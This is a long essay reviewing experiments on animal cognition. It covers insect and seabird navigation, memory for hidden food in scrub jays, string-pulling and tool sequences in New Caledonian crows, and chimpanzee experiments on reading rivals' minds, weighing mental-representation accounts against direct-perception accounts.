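The evidence suggests that bees store the positions of several places relative to the hive and can travel between them by routes they have never flown. Bees also seem to link these places to the look of the land, because displaced bees recover and displaced ants don't. It is still unclear whether the landmarks themselves belong to a single layout, and the word "proves" in the title of Cheeseman and colleagues' paper was too strong. The case for a map is stronger in mammals, where it rests partly on recordings from place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular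 spot.

### Sequences of places, winds and smells

*Animal navigation without mental representation* (van Woerkum, 2023) gives the fullest account of navigation on the direct view. It starts from Gibson's idea of a vista, the stretch of surroundings an animal can see from roughly where it is. As the animal rounds a hill or passes through trees, one vista goes out of sight and the next one opens, a change Gibson called a transition. Someone who knows a route knows which vista follows which, and can follow the route without needing a view from above. In an experiment by the psychologist Harry Heft, people who watched a film of only the transitions along a route later found their way better than people who had watched only the vistas, and almost as well as people who had seen both.

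The open sea has structure, even without hills to look around. Sailors in Micronesia divide a voyage into stages according to the star under which a distant reference island would lie, although the island is usually below the horizon and may not exist. As they sail, they attend to swells, winds, stars and birds. Van Woerkum generalises from vistas and transitions to segments, the shifts between them, and the sequences they form, and applies these terms to albatrosses, which cross hundreds of kilometres of ocean partly by smell. Tiny animals grazing on plankton cause the release of a gas that smells of the sea, and there is more of it above underwater mountains, where currents bring up nutrients. An albatross could learn that the smell rises, stays strong, weakens and rises again on the way to a feeding ground. Van Woerkum thinks the bird need not represent the feeding ground before it leaves,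 since it can settle its destination on the way.

Van Woerkum also suspects that researchers who look for cognitive maps in animals are attributing a human practice to them. People learned to think of the land as if from above by making charts and using compasses, and van Woerkum-Rooker suggests that the term "cognitive map" may be best kept for humans. This warning is reasonable for pictures of the land from above, but it applies less to the ant's running total, which contains no such picture.

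The account applies fairly well to bees that fly home across land they know. A displaced bee would come upon a familiar segment and carry on from there, which is close to what Cheung and colleagues propose. It applies less well to Wang's bees, since a bee can't have learned a sequence that ends at a place it has never been. It also fits seabirds poorly. Padget, Stanley and colleagues (2019), in *Shearwaters know the direction and distance home*, found that shearwaters returning from foraging trips know which way home is and how far, but do not take account of obstacles in between. A bird that had learned the way home as a sequence of segments, or that had a detailed map, should know that land is in the way, so a stored distance and direction fits the finding better.

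Van Woerkum lists path integration among the simpler skills and says it depends on the animal's own body and senses. Van Woerkum ends by asking what might count as a segment for a desert ant, but does not explain how an ant behaves after someone has moved it. The surroundings can explain little of this behaviour. Wittlinger's channel was plain from end to end, its grains of sand were too small for the ants to see, and the floor looked the same at 5.75 metres, where the ants on stumps stopped, as at 15.30 metres.

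The ant feels its strides one after another as it runs home, and they give it information. A defender might therefore answer that the run is a sequence after all, with the strides as its segments. But the ant can't tell from the feel of a stride whether to stop after 400 strides or 1,000. That depends on the outward journey, which is already over. As Gallistel argued, the ant can't get the number from learning either.

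The defender's remaining option is to accept the running total but deny that it has content, as Hutto and Myin do with other inner stand-ins. This still concedes that the ant carries some of the information it needs to get home, because its surroundings do not supply all of it.

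## Hidden food and tools: what jays and crows do about things they cannot see

A desert ant has to keep track of its nest and perhaps a feeding place or two, but a jay that stores food has to find many hidden items, some of which go bad while it is away. It might rely on a stored record of what it hid, where, and how long ago, or on cues from its surroundings. Much of the argument is about an experiment that Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published in 1998.

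### Worms that rot and peanuts that keep

Scrub jays prefer wax worms (moth larvae) to peanuts, but worms rot and peanuts last. Clayton and Dickinson gave each jay a sand-filled ice-cube tray with a clear cover over one half, and the bird buried one of the foods in the open half. It buried the other food in the other half 120 hours later, and got the whole tray back four hours after that. On some trials the jay buried the worms last, so they had been in the sand for four hours and were still good. On others it buried them first, so they had been there for 124 hours.

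The experimenters had raised the jays by hand, so they could control what each bird knew about old worms. Birds in the Degrade group learned in practice trials that worms left for 124 hours were rotten. For the Replenish group, the experimenters put in fresh worms just before each search, so these birds never found a rotten one. For the Pilfer group, they removed the old worms, as a thief might.

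On the test trials, they removed all the food and replaced the sand, so the birds had no food to see or smell. Each trial also used a new tray with a distinct arrangement of Lego bricks around it, so no bird could search a familiar spot out of habit. The table shows how many birds searched the worm side first.

| Group | What the birds had learned about old worms | Worms buried 4 hours ago | Worms buried 124 hours ago |
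|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade | They rot | 80% | 0% |
| Replenish | They are still fresh | 100% | 100% |
| Pilfer | They disappear | 100% | 71% |

The groups were small. The analysis excluded six of the 23 birds because they did not bury both foods, which left five in the Degrade group. But all five went to the peanuts first when the worms were old.

The Replenish birds had waited just as long and still went to the worms, which rules out the explanation that jays forget where they put worms sooner than where they put peanuts. The Degrade birds would have shown the same pattern if they had searched whichever half they filled most recently, but they had little chance to learn that rule. In at least four pairs of practice trials, they had buried the two foods one straight after the other and recovered them after either four or 124 hours, so they could not have used the rule to tell when to avoid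 the worms. *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and time, reports that follow-up experiments also ruled out the relative familiarity of the trays as an explanation.

Later experiments made it harder to explain the jays' searching by simple association. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, report that jays adjust their searching when food decays at an unexpected rate, and that they can learn the reverse pattern, in which a food is better after a long wait than a short one. In the decay experiments, the jays buried some crickets, then learned that crickets decayed at a different rate than they had expected, and only then went back for the ones they had buried.

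Suppose a jay buries crickets in one tray and then discovers somewhere else that crickets of that age have already gone off. If burying crickets had merely made the first tray attractive, it should still be attractive, because nothing has happened to it. A jay that now avoids the tray seems to have remembered that it holds crickets separately from whether crickets are worth digging up, so that it could combine that memory with what it later learned about their age. The rat that responded less to a tone after its food had made it ill showed the same kind of flexibility.

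### Why "episodic-like"

Clayton and Dickinson called what they had found "episodic-like" memory. Episodic memory is memory for events a person has lived through, such as last night's dinner, rather than for facts. The psychologist Endel Tulving, who introduced the distinction, at first defined it as memory for dated events and how they relate in time and space. He later added the experience of mentally travelling back to the event, or autonoetic consciousness. A jay's searching can show that its memory meets the early definition. Nobody knows what behaviour would show that a bird relives the moment of burying a worm, so Clayton and Dickinson added "-like" and made no claim about whether jays do this.

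*Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* gives three criteria for calling a memory episodic-like. The animal must recall what happened, where and when. It must hold these together as a single representation, and the memory must not specify in advance what the animal will do with it. The cricket experiments are most relevant to the last criterion, because the jays used an old memory in a way they could not have foreseen when they formed it.

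The flexibility may have limits. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* reports that, when burying food, the jays showed no preference based on how long they would have to wait to recover it. A jay would benefit from taking the wait into account, since thieves may get to the food first.

In *Episodic memory in animals?*, the psychologist Thomas Zentall (2025) thinks the criteria do not test for episodic memory, because one can know what happened, where and when without remembering the event. Many people know, for example, that the Declaration of Independence was signed in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776. He suggests that a jay may likewise update what it knows about each store of food as time passes. It may first know that there are good worms on the left and, some days later, that there are bad worms there, without ever thinking back to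 burying them.

This is a serious objection to calling the memory episodic, but not to calling it a representation, since knowing that there are bad worms on the left also meets the strict definition. Zentall and Clayton disagree about whether the jay's memory concerns a past event or the present condition of a hiding place, but either would be inconsistent with the direct view.

Zentall would prefer to test animals with an unexpected question about something they had no reason to memorise. In one of his experiments, pigeons first learned to choose a red light if they had just pecked and a green light if they had not. In a different task, they then saw a yellow light that always came before food and a blue light that never did. Pigeons tend to peck at a light that precedes food even if pecking earns them nothing. When the red and green lights unexpectedly appeared, the birds chose according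 to whether they had pecked. In related experiments, pigeons correctly indicated whether they had just eaten in more than 66 per cent of trials, and which side they had pecked in more than 71 per cent.

These pigeons had to remember for only a few seconds. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory* describes a similar test on a member of the crow family. Seven jays watched an experimenter hide food and later had to find it using visual details of the hiding place that had not mattered while they watched. They did better than chance. Reward seems unlikely to have trained the jays to store details that had never been useful to them.

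### A repeat with four trays

Clayton and Dickinson's jays had only two places to search, so a bird avoiding rotten worms had to search where the peanuts were, whether or not it remembered them. To address this, Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025, *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*) gave jays four trays. Each bird buried worms in one tray and pine nuts in another, in two consecutive 15-minute sessions, while covers kept it out of the other two. It returned either four or 76 hours later to find all four trays open and all the food gone.

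Only four of the eleven jays completed both tests. The others had rigid habits about where they stored food, or stopped storing it. After four hours, all four birds went first to the worm tray, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times. After 76 hours, one bird went first to the pine nuts, one to the worms and two to trays they had never used. Another four jays completed only the 76-hour test. Of all eight, three started with the pine nuts, two with the worms and three with an unused tray, which is close to what guessing would produce.

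Over the whole 20 minutes, the birds searched the pine-nut tray most after the long wait, as a jay with a good memory should, but the four birds varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant. Worsfold and colleagues also distinguished pokes into a single cell of the tray from broad sweeps with an open beak. After the short wait, the birds clearly preferred the worm tray when poking, but not when sweeping. This makes sense if a jay pokes where it expects to find something and sweeps when it is unsure.

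Worsfold and colleagues think their results add confidence to the earlier findings. That seems right for the birds' preference for fresh worms, but the evidence that they switch to the lasting food comes mainly from the original experiments and their successors. Most of those experiments come from one group of researchers, although Zentall notes that magpies and black-capped chickadees, which also store food, have passed versions of the test.

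### Whether the jay's day could tell it

Van Woerkum objects here, as with cognitive maps, that researchers start from a human ability and then look for traces of it in other species. Van Woerkum-Rooker calls the result "anthropofabrication", which means making animals look like us by picking out the features that seem human and ignoring the rest.

*The Evolution of Episodic-Like Memory* (van Woerkum, 2021) offers an alternative that treats remembering as a result of perceptual learning. To remember is to know what to do now because of what happened in similar situations before. A jay's surroundings contain far more information than a tray of sand suggests. Night falls and the lights come back on, keepers bring food, and the bird gets hungry and eats. On this reading, these events indicate whether the worms are still good, and the jay has learned through experience to respond to them. Van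 Woerkum also describes the experiment in terms of nested affordances, much as in the case of the banana and the front door.

This could well explain how a jay tells a long wait from a short one, since counting nights would be enough, but it explains less well how the jay knows which side to search. In Clayton and Dickinson's test, every search came 124 hours after the first burying and four hours after the second. On both kinds of trial, the jay had therefore been through the same nights and meals, and had gone without food for the last four hours. The trials differed only in which food the jay had buried first and on which side. Nothing in the following days repeated that information, and nothing in the tray showed it, since the sand was fresh and the food was gone.

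A defender of the view that animals act directly on the world can answer that "worms, five nights, peanuts" is a different sequence from "peanuts, five nights, worms", and that the jay has become attuned to the whole sequence. But the start of the sequence, like the ant's outward strides, was over long before the search, so the jay must have kept something from it.

An experimenter could test van Woerkum's account of timing by changing the number of nights a jay experiences in a given period. If the lights went off every few hours, for instance, a jay might live through five short nights in a day and a half. If it then avoided worms that were still fresh, it would be judging time by nights. If it still treated them as fresh, it would probably have some internal measure of time. Neither result would show whether the jay has a stored record. A jay that counts nights may be using them to date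 a record, just as an ant uses its strides to measure a distance it then remembers.

To tell attunement from a stored record, the experimenter has to change the value of what the jay buried without letting the bird practise. The cricket experiments come close to this. A jay that relies on practised sequences has learned that crickets are worth digging up after a short wait, so it should keep digging until it has been disappointed a few times, whereas a jay with a record can switch on its first search. The best reply in defence of attunement is that the jay has learned something new about crickets in general, so the tray no longer offers what it did. But the objection to the banana case applies again, since the tray offered crickets only to the bird that had buried them there.

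The experiments on hidden food provide quite strong evidence that birds store a record of what they hid and where. The evidence that the record also includes a time is good but more limited, and van Woerkum may be right about where the time comes from. We would need recordings from the brains of birds that store food to learn what such a record consists of.

### Pulling up meat on a string

New Caledonian crows make and use tools in the wild, and they quickly solve a puzzle that people have been setting birds since at least the sixteenth century. A piece of meat hangs from a perch on a long string, and the bird has to pull up a length of string, hold it under one foot and pull again, several times over. Many small birds learn this slowly or never, but some crows and parrots do it within seconds. A popular explanation, called insight, is that the bird runs through the actions in its mind,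 sees that they would bring up the meat, and then carries them out.

Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010), in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, proposed that the crow needs no such preview, because seeing each pull bring the meat nearer and each step on the string hold it there encourages the bird to repeat the actions. They tested twelve wild-caught crows in three groups of four. In the group that began with ordinary string pulling, three birds got the meat on their first trial. The researchers then hung the string through a hole three centimetres wide in a sheet of plywood, so that a crow could see the meat only from directly above. Even from there, the crow could not easily tell whether the meat had moved, because an object coming straight towards the eye seems to move very little.

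The share of pulls that the birds followed with a step on the string fell from about 96 per cent to 56 per cent, and they made ten times as many errors. A crow that had already worked out the solution should have coped. The birds went wrong 9 per cent of the time when they looked down the hole just before pulling and stepping, and 63 per cent of the time when they did not. All four crows got worse, which is the strongest result four birds can give, but it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

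Another four crows tried the plywood version with no experience of strings. One solved it, by gradual trial and error. A bird named Español pulled at the string 188 times and never stepped on it. The last four had a mirror beside the apparatus that let them see the meat from the side, and two of them solved the puzzle about as efficiently as the experienced crows. Taylor and colleagues called the mirror result weak because so few birds succeeded.

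When the experienced crows were close to the hole, their most common error was to pull once, step once and then stop. A bird that knew how these actions led to the food would have had a reason to carry on. An advocate of insight could object that the hole made the task harder to carry out, even for a bird that understood it, but that would explain fumbled steps rather than stopping.

In 2012 Taylor, Brenna Knaebe and Russell Gray removed the difficulty of seeing but kept the delay before pulling moved the food. They laid strings out horizontally and coiled the connected one, so that the first pulls only took up slack. Humans succeeded, but no crow showed a significant preference for the connected string, and only one ever got the food.

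The crows in the 2010 study also seemed not to understand that the string has to be attached to the meat. They had to choose between two crossed strings, one holding meat and the other a rock. They picked the string with the meat on 44 per cent of trials when the strings were the same colour and 55 per cent when they were different colours. With patterned strings they were right on only 33 per cent of trials, because they tended to pull the string that started directly above the meat.

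Parrots show a similar mix of quick success and failure on string-pulling tasks. In Wakonig, Auersperg and O'Hara (2021), *String-pulling in the Goffin's cockatoo (Cacatua goffiniana)*, seven of twelve cockatoos got the reward on their first attempt, but how well they chose between two strings depended heavily on how the strings were arranged. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task* points out that a bird able to simulate its own pulling should pick the connected string without trial and error. The kea, a New Zealand parrot also known for pulling strings, did not do this.

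These results fit the direct view well. The crow keeps acting because it sees the effects of its actions, and when that feedback is interrupted, performance that looked like foresight breaks down. The direct view still has to explain why greenfinches and canaries, which can also learn from the results of their actions, do not solve the puzzle at once. Taylor and colleagues suggest that birds with larger associative areas in the brain connect an action with its visible result more quickly. They describe this as embodied cognition, in which an animal builds complex behaviour from the consequences of its own actions without planning it first.

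### Tools behind a screen

The string experiments concern the unseen effect of an action. Other experiments test memory for an unseen object, using a series of hiding games that psychologists first devised for babies. In the final and hardest stage, an experimenter puts an object into a small cup, moves the cup behind a screen, secretly leaves the object there and brings back the empty cup. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of juveniles in seven species and reports that members of the crow family can reach this stage. Researchers usually take success to show a flexible mental representation of the object. A bird could also pass the simplest version of this test by searching the cup and then the last place the cup had been, but it would still have to remember where that was.

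New Caledonian crows can use one tool to get another, then use the second to get food. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (2009), Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues tested seven captive crows on tasks with up to three tools. They warned that several different processes could produce such sequences. If all the parts are in view, a crow may choose each step without planning the whole sequence.

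In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) kept the parts of each problem out of sight of one another. They built a wooden screen with a large compartment on each of three sides and a small one on the fourth, so a crow could see into only one at a time. The crow had a minute to look around before an experimenter placed a tool in the small compartment.

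In one version of the first experiment, the crow started with a short stick. One large compartment held a tube with a stone in it, another held a tube with a longer stick, and the third held a box with meat on a collapsing platform. A stone dropped into the box would release the meat, but a stick would not. So the crow had to carry the short stick to the tube with the stone, get the stone out and take it to the box. The useful tube was sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. In the reverse version, the crow started with a stone and had to use it to get a stick, which could reach meat in a tube.

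The second experiment mixed these two versions with a shortcut. In the shortcut, the crow started with a stone, the meat was already in the box, and the other two compartments held sticks it did not need. A crow that always went for a tool first would fail. In the third experiment, the crow saw the same kind of tool in two different devices and had to remember which device its starting tool could open. To pass, a bird had to get 16 of 20 trials right. A bird choosing at random between two options would do this about six times in a thousand.

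| Task | Crows that reached the standard |
|---|---|
| First experiment, starting with a stick | 11 of 14 |
| First experiment, starting with a stone | 4 of 14 |
| Second experiment, with shortcuts | 4 of 8 |
| Third experiment, starting with a stick | 3 of 3 |
| Third experiment, starting with a stone | 1 of 3 |

Some crows took more than 40 trials. Others were right almost from the start, and a crow named Saturn made no mistakes in 20 trials. Saturn then failed the second experiment. In 2018, Gruber and colleagues tried to make sure that the birds decided before setting off by stopping the trial if a crow carried its tool to a device, looked, and went elsewhere. The 2017 crows could change their minds in this way, but when the researchers counted only trials on which a crow went straight to one device, two crows still chose well, getting 12 out of 14 and 14 out of 18 right.

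This is strong evidence that the crows represented things they could not see, a more modest conclusion than that of Gruber and colleagues, who call it conclusive evidence that birds can plan several steps ahead while using tools. Each crow had to remember, for up to 15 seconds, what was in the hidden compartments, and the arrangement changed from trial to trial. A crow could not easily store this information in its position, as the maze-solving robots did, because it had to go to the same small compartment on every trial to collect its tool. A state that stands for a stone behind a screen and sends the crow to the correct side meets the strict definition of a representation.

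The claim about planning is less secure, mainly because of the training. Before the experiments, the crows had learned which tool works with which device. They had also learned to carry the right tool round the screen, and made about 31 errors on average when the two tools lay in different compartments. After this training, a crow could pass the first experiment with the rule "holding a stick, go to the stone", without thinking ahead to the meat. In the third experiment, the rule "take the stick to the tube" would have been enough. The shortcuts make such a simple rule less likely, because a crow with a stone had to do different things depending on where the meat was. But a crow might have learned that too over 25 or more rewarded trials.

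Two of the three crows failed the version of the third experiment that started with a stone. This counts against both explanations, because the rule "take the stone to the box" would have solved it, and so would a plan. Gruber and colleagues suggest that holding a stone takes up more of a crow's attention than holding a stick, because wild crows use sticks but not stones. They leave open whether the crows represent the whole route or only the points where they must decide.

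Other work on the same device suggests that the crows' knowledge of it is shallow. In *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016) watched crows come up with the idea of dropping an object onto the platform. The birds paid no attention to the object's weight, even though the platform collapses only under something heavy. So a crow may remember exactly where a stone is without knowing why dropping it makes the platform collapse.

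*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* tested the birds' foresight over a longer gap. The crows saw an experimenter set up one of several devices and later chose among objects before they could use the device. Only four of the nine birds completed the training, and three of those four changed their choice of object to suit the device they had seen, so they were not just taking a favourite.

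### Making an object from memory

A bird that remembers where a stone is may be storing only "stone, left". In *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism* (2018), Sarah Jelbert and colleagues tested whether New Caledonian crows could remember what an object looks like well enough to make one. The crows first learned that putting pieces of card of one size into a device earned food, and that pieces of another size did not. The researchers then gave them a large sheet of card and no ready-made pieces, and the crows tore off pieces that matched the rewarded ones in relative size.

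In training, the researchers had rewarded the crows for tearing card of any size, so the birds had not learned a tearing movement that happened to give the right result. During the test, the crows got no extra reward for the right size and had no example in view to copy. One crow, Emma, tore pieces close to the size of the earlier ones and trimmed some that were too large.

In earlier experiments, the birds earned food only for making pieces of the right colour, so they might have learned the colour during the test itself. *Hooded crows (Corvus cornix) manufacture objects relative to a mental template* reports a later study that addressed this problem by rewarding half of the pieces at random, whatever their colour. Hooded crows do not specialise in tools, but all three birds began tearing pieces without training, and their pieces matched the remembered examples in colour and relative size.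 Goffin's cockatoos have done something similar, though some first had to learn to tear card.

*Object manufacture based on a memorized template*, the study of the cockatoos, distinguishes recognising a thing when it is there from recalling it well enough to produce it. Making a piece of card seems to require recall, but recognition could be enough if a crow started tearing with no particular size in mind and stopped when the piece looked right. A bird building a nest can see which twig fits next in much the same way. Emma's trimming fits either account, since she could see each piece while she worked.

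Even to recognize a piece of the right size, the crow must remember something about the earlier pieces, because a blank sheet of card, unlike a half-built nest, does not show what size is needed. In this task a follower of Gibson has to attribute the size to the crow's learning, and the learned size may no longer earn a reward.

A bird can remember a template without being clever. The neuroscientist Andreas Nieder told Nautilus (*Crows Are Even Smarter Than We Thought*, 2024) that a young song sparrow can mistakenly learn a swamp sparrow's song and then have difficulty finding a mate. Such templates may become fixed in the brain, and Nieder says they may then represent the opposite of intelligence. The sparrow's song is still a good example of an inner standard that can be wrong and that outlasts the experience that formed it.

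### The same birds on both sides

Taylor and Gray worked on both the string experiments and the screen study, and both used New Caledonian crows. In the string experiments, birds stopped pulling when they could no longer see the meat rise, while in the screen study, birds remembered a stone round the corner. These results are compatible because the tasks require different knowledge. To pull the string without seeing the meat rise, a crow needs to know what its next action will do, whereas to choose a side of the screen, it needs to know where something is. The crows in the screen study also had far more practice at their task than the string-pullers had at theirs.

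To find out which difference matters, researchers could give crows as much practice with hidden strings as Gruber's birds had with the screen, then change the arrangement of the strings. If the crows still failed, their difficulty would seem to be in predicting effects they cannot see. If they succeeded, the earlier failures might only reflect a lack of training.

Scrub jays show the same unevenness. They keep track of which of their worms have rotted, but *Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica) solve multiple-string problems* reports that they choose among strings by the relative positions of the string and the reward. The crow family therefore provides evidence for both views. Its members act on stored information about hidden food and tools, but they pull up strings largely by watching what happens.

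## Telling mind-reading from behaviour-reading

An animal competing for food might act on what it thinks its rivals have seen, or only on where they stood and which way they faced. Researchers have debated this question longest about chimpanzees, and most of the debate concerns one kind of experiment.

### Competing for fruit

In the 1990s, chimpanzees did poorly on tests of whether they understand seeing. They begged for food from a person with a bucket over her head as readily as from one holding a bucket on her shoulder. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello suspected the task was the problem. Chimpanzees seldom have a helpful human offering them food, but they compete with each other for it all the time.

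In one set of experiments, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee wait in cages on either side of an empty one. Each can look under a partly raised door while a person puts food in the middle cage, and then the doors open. The dominant takes any food it can see and reach, so the subordinate does best by going for food the dominant can't see.

In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) put out two pieces of food for a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee. Both animals could see one piece, but a small barrier hid the other from the dominant. Subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often. They had a short head start, and on some trials they had to choose while the dominant's door was shut, so they were not just avoiding whatever the dominant was moving towards. They also seemed to know that a transparent barrier hides nothing.

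Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, asked whether subordinates also take into account what a rival saw earlier. An experimenter put one piece of fruit behind one of two cloth bags, on the side facing the subordinate, who always watched. Sometimes the dominant watched too, and sometimes its door was shut. On other trials the dominant saw the fruit go behind one bag, but the experimenter then closed its door and moved the fruit to the other bag. In a matching control, the dominant also saw the move. When the subordinate chose, it always faced the same scene of two bags, one piece of fruit and a closed door.

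Nine subordinates were paired with higher-ranking groupmates, in 33 pairings. Eight of them got the fruit more often when the dominant had not seen it hidden, and the ninth did equally well either way. The count was the same when the experimenter had moved the fruit while the dominant wasn't watching. If the subordinates had chosen at random, all eight would have differed in the predicted direction only once in 256 times. Sometimes, when the dominant had seen the fruit hidden, a subordinate stayed in its own cage for the full 30 seconds, staring at the closed door.

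In a second experiment, a dominant always watched the fruit being hidden, but on half the trials the experimenters replaced that dominant with another during a 90-second delay. Seven of the eight subordinates got more fruit when they faced the newcomer, and one did equally well against both.

Hare and colleagues could rule out several simple explanations. Subordinates did no better in later sessions, so they were probably not learning a trick during the test. Dominants went for the fruit about as often whether or not they had seen it hidden, so subordinates could not have learned that uninformed rivals stay away. Fear of a dominant staring at the food would not explain the results either, because subordinates that had faced the same stare still went for the fruit when the experimenter moved it.

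A third experiment used two pieces of hidden fruit, and the dominant knew where only one of them was. Subordinates showed no clear preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues noticed that in 34 per cent of trials the dominant now followed the subordinate to whichever bag it chose, so what the dominant had seen did not matter. They also said that keeping track of two pieces might have been too hard for the chimpanzees. Later, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, again found that subordinates preferred food the dominant could not see, but only in some contexts. The space in which the animals competed made a critical difference.

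### Why better controls do not help

Povinelli and Vonk accept that the subordinate predicts what its rival will do, but they object that this kind of experiment can't show how. Philosophers call this objection the logical problem.

1. A chimpanzee cannot perceive a rival's seeing. It has to infer it from something observable, such as an unobstructed line from the rival's eyes to the food, known as the line of gaze.
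2. To make use of the inference, it must also know what seeing leads to, which is that rivals go for food they see.
3. A chimpanzee that knows both things has all it needs to predict directly that rivals go for food in their line of gaze.
4. A chimpanzee that knew only this direct link, and had no idea of seeing, would behave in the same way.
5. The behaviour therefore does not show that the chimpanzee thinks about seeing as well as about the line of gaze.

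Both kinds of chimpanzee would pass every version of the test with a single piece of fruit, as the table shows.

| Before the subordinate chose | What a mind-reader would think | What a behaviour-reader would think |
|---|---|---|
| The dominant watched the hiding | It knows where the fruit is | It was facing the fruit when the fruit went there |
| The dominant's door was shut | It does not know | It was not facing the fruit |
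| The experimenter moved the fruit behind the dominant's back | It does not know where the fruit is now | It was not facing the fruit when the fruit went where it is now |
| A new dominant replaced the one that had watched | This one never saw it | This one was not there |

Hare and colleagues' controls are good, but they rule out only particular cues. Each control changes something the chimpanzee can observe, and a new behaviour-reading explanation can include that change. Hare's team also thought natural situations would be the best place to look for mind-reading. Povinelli and Vonk think the opposite, because natural selection and long experience are most likely to have supplied good behavioural rules for those situations.

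The argument's conclusion is only that the evidence is lacking, and another premise is needed to conclude that chimpanzees do not think about seeing. Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, describes a version that adds a rule of parsimony, under which researchers should not credit an animal with reasoning about mental states if a lower-level explanation will do. Borg points out that this rule could also apply to infants who can't yet talk, and even to adults whenever they react to other people without saying why. Povinelli does not take it that far, but the rule seems too strong if it implies that most people are not mind-reading for most of the day.

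To choose correctly after 90 seconds, with the door shut, even the behaviour-reader in the table has to keep a record of which rival was facing which bag. That record is about a past event, guides the choice and could be wrong. So the subordinate seems to have a mental representation even if the sceptics are right about mind-reading.

### One variable in place of many links

Andrew Whiten, a psychologist who studies apes, proposed a way to tell when behaviour-reading becomes mind-reading. Suppose a chimpanzee uses four cues: whether a rival's eyes are open, whether its head is turned towards the food, whether a barrier is transparent, and whether the rival was present when the food was placed. Suppose these cues affect whether the chimpanzee takes food, makes a visual gesture, or covers a part of its body it wants to hide. If it has a separate rule for each pairing of cue and response, it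 needs 4 × 3 = 12 links. If every cue instead feeds into one inner state that affects all three responses, it needs only 4 + 3 = 7. Whiten calls such a state an intervening variable and thinks it could amount to treating the rival as seeing.

With *m* cues and *n* responses, the single variable takes fewer links when

$$mn > m + n, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad (m-1)(n-1) > 1$$

With two cues and two responses, there are four links with or without the variable. With only one response, the variable always adds a link, giving *m* + 1 instead of *m*. In the food competition, the subordinate decides only whether to go for the food. However many ways the experimenters vary what the dominant can see, the variable can't reduce the number of links unless the same cues also govern some other response.

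According to *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, which tests ravens with a peephole, Whiten's idea comes closest to a criterion that both sides could accept. But a sceptic can accept the variable and deny that it is mental. Povinelli and Vonk had already proposed that chimpanzees use abstract categories of behaviour, and a category such as "has a line of gaze to the food" would also connect four cues to three responses with seven links. If the chimpanzee then inferred seeing from the line of gaze, it would need an eighth link. Povinelli and Vonk therefore think that economy favours the sceptic.

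A defender of animal mind-reading can reply that an open eye, a clear barrier and having been there earlier share no single observable feature, so a state that groups them together is already a state about seeing. The sceptics Povinelli and Derek Penn partly conceded this in 2007, when they wrote that recognising different-looking behaviours as products of the same underlying mental state would be genuine mind-reading. The disagreement is then about whether the cues do share something observable.

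The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck applies economy to the chimpanzee's own model of its rivals, where it might bring a practical benefit, rather than to the scientist's theory. According to the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015), she uses statisticians' criteria for choosing among models, which penalise models with many adjustable quantities because these tend to fit accidents in the data and predict new cases badly. A chimpanzee with 12 separate links would have to learn each from a few encounters, while one with a shared variable could pool its experience. With the shared variable, a fifth cue would require one new link instead of three.

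This is a good reason why natural selection might favour a shared variable, and it suggests an experiment. Researchers could teach a chimpanzee a new cue while it competes for food, then test whether it immediately uses the cue when it gestures. Immediate transfer would be evidence of a shared variable, but not that the variable represents seeing, because a category for lines of gaze would combine experience from the two situations just as well.

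### Whether the problem is special to animals

Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, argues that the logical problem is a case of a familiar puzzle about science. The philosopher Carl Hempel asked in 1958 why a science should mention anything unobservable. If a theory about electrons correctly predicts an instrument's reading from its set-up, there must be a law that links the set-up directly to the reading, and scientists could use that law without mentioning electrons. Hempel called this the theoretician's dilemma, but he did not think that being able to leave electrons out was a reason to do so.

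Halina treats the chimpanzee as a theoretician. A mind-reader that isn't telepathic must start from something observable and end with a prediction about behaviour, so there will always be a rule that links the two without attributing a mental state. No single experiment could therefore rule out behaviour-reading, even if the animal were a perfect mind-reader. Failing a test that only a telepathic animal could pass tells us little about whether the animal reads minds.

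Halina proposes instead to consider many experiments together, using what John Stuart Mill called the method of agreement. If situations that lead to the same effect have only one factor in common, that factor probably matters. Chimpanzees treat others as not seeing when the others face away or have their eyes closed, or when something opaque blocks their view. They treat others as seeing when the others are looking now, when they looked earlier and, in an experiment with clear and opaque tunnels, when they merely could look. Halina thinks the situations in each group have only the others' mental state in common.

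The philosopher Robert Lurz, a sceptic about the existing experiments, replies that line of gaze accounts for many of these results. A sceptic might stretch the idea to cover any line that does run, did run or could run from the eyes to the food. This category is clumsy, but a chimpanzee could apply it without any idea of seeing. Halina accepts that a cue common to all the experiments would undermine the case for mind-reading. But sceptics who proposed such a cue would be making an empirical claim that experiments could count against, so they could no longer say that this kind of experiment is useless in principle.

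Sceptics would then have to say beforehand which rules they expect chimpanzees to have. Halina cites a complaint by Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers that behaviour-reading explanations "predict" findings only after someone has made them. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, add that researchers seldom have evidence that an animal has had the experiences it would need to learn the supposed rule. Both complaints seem fair, but advocates of mind-reading sometimes explain results after the fact too. Hare's team predicted that subordinates would prefer the fruit the dominant had not seen hidden. They found no preference when there were two pieces, and then attributed this to how the dominants had behaved.

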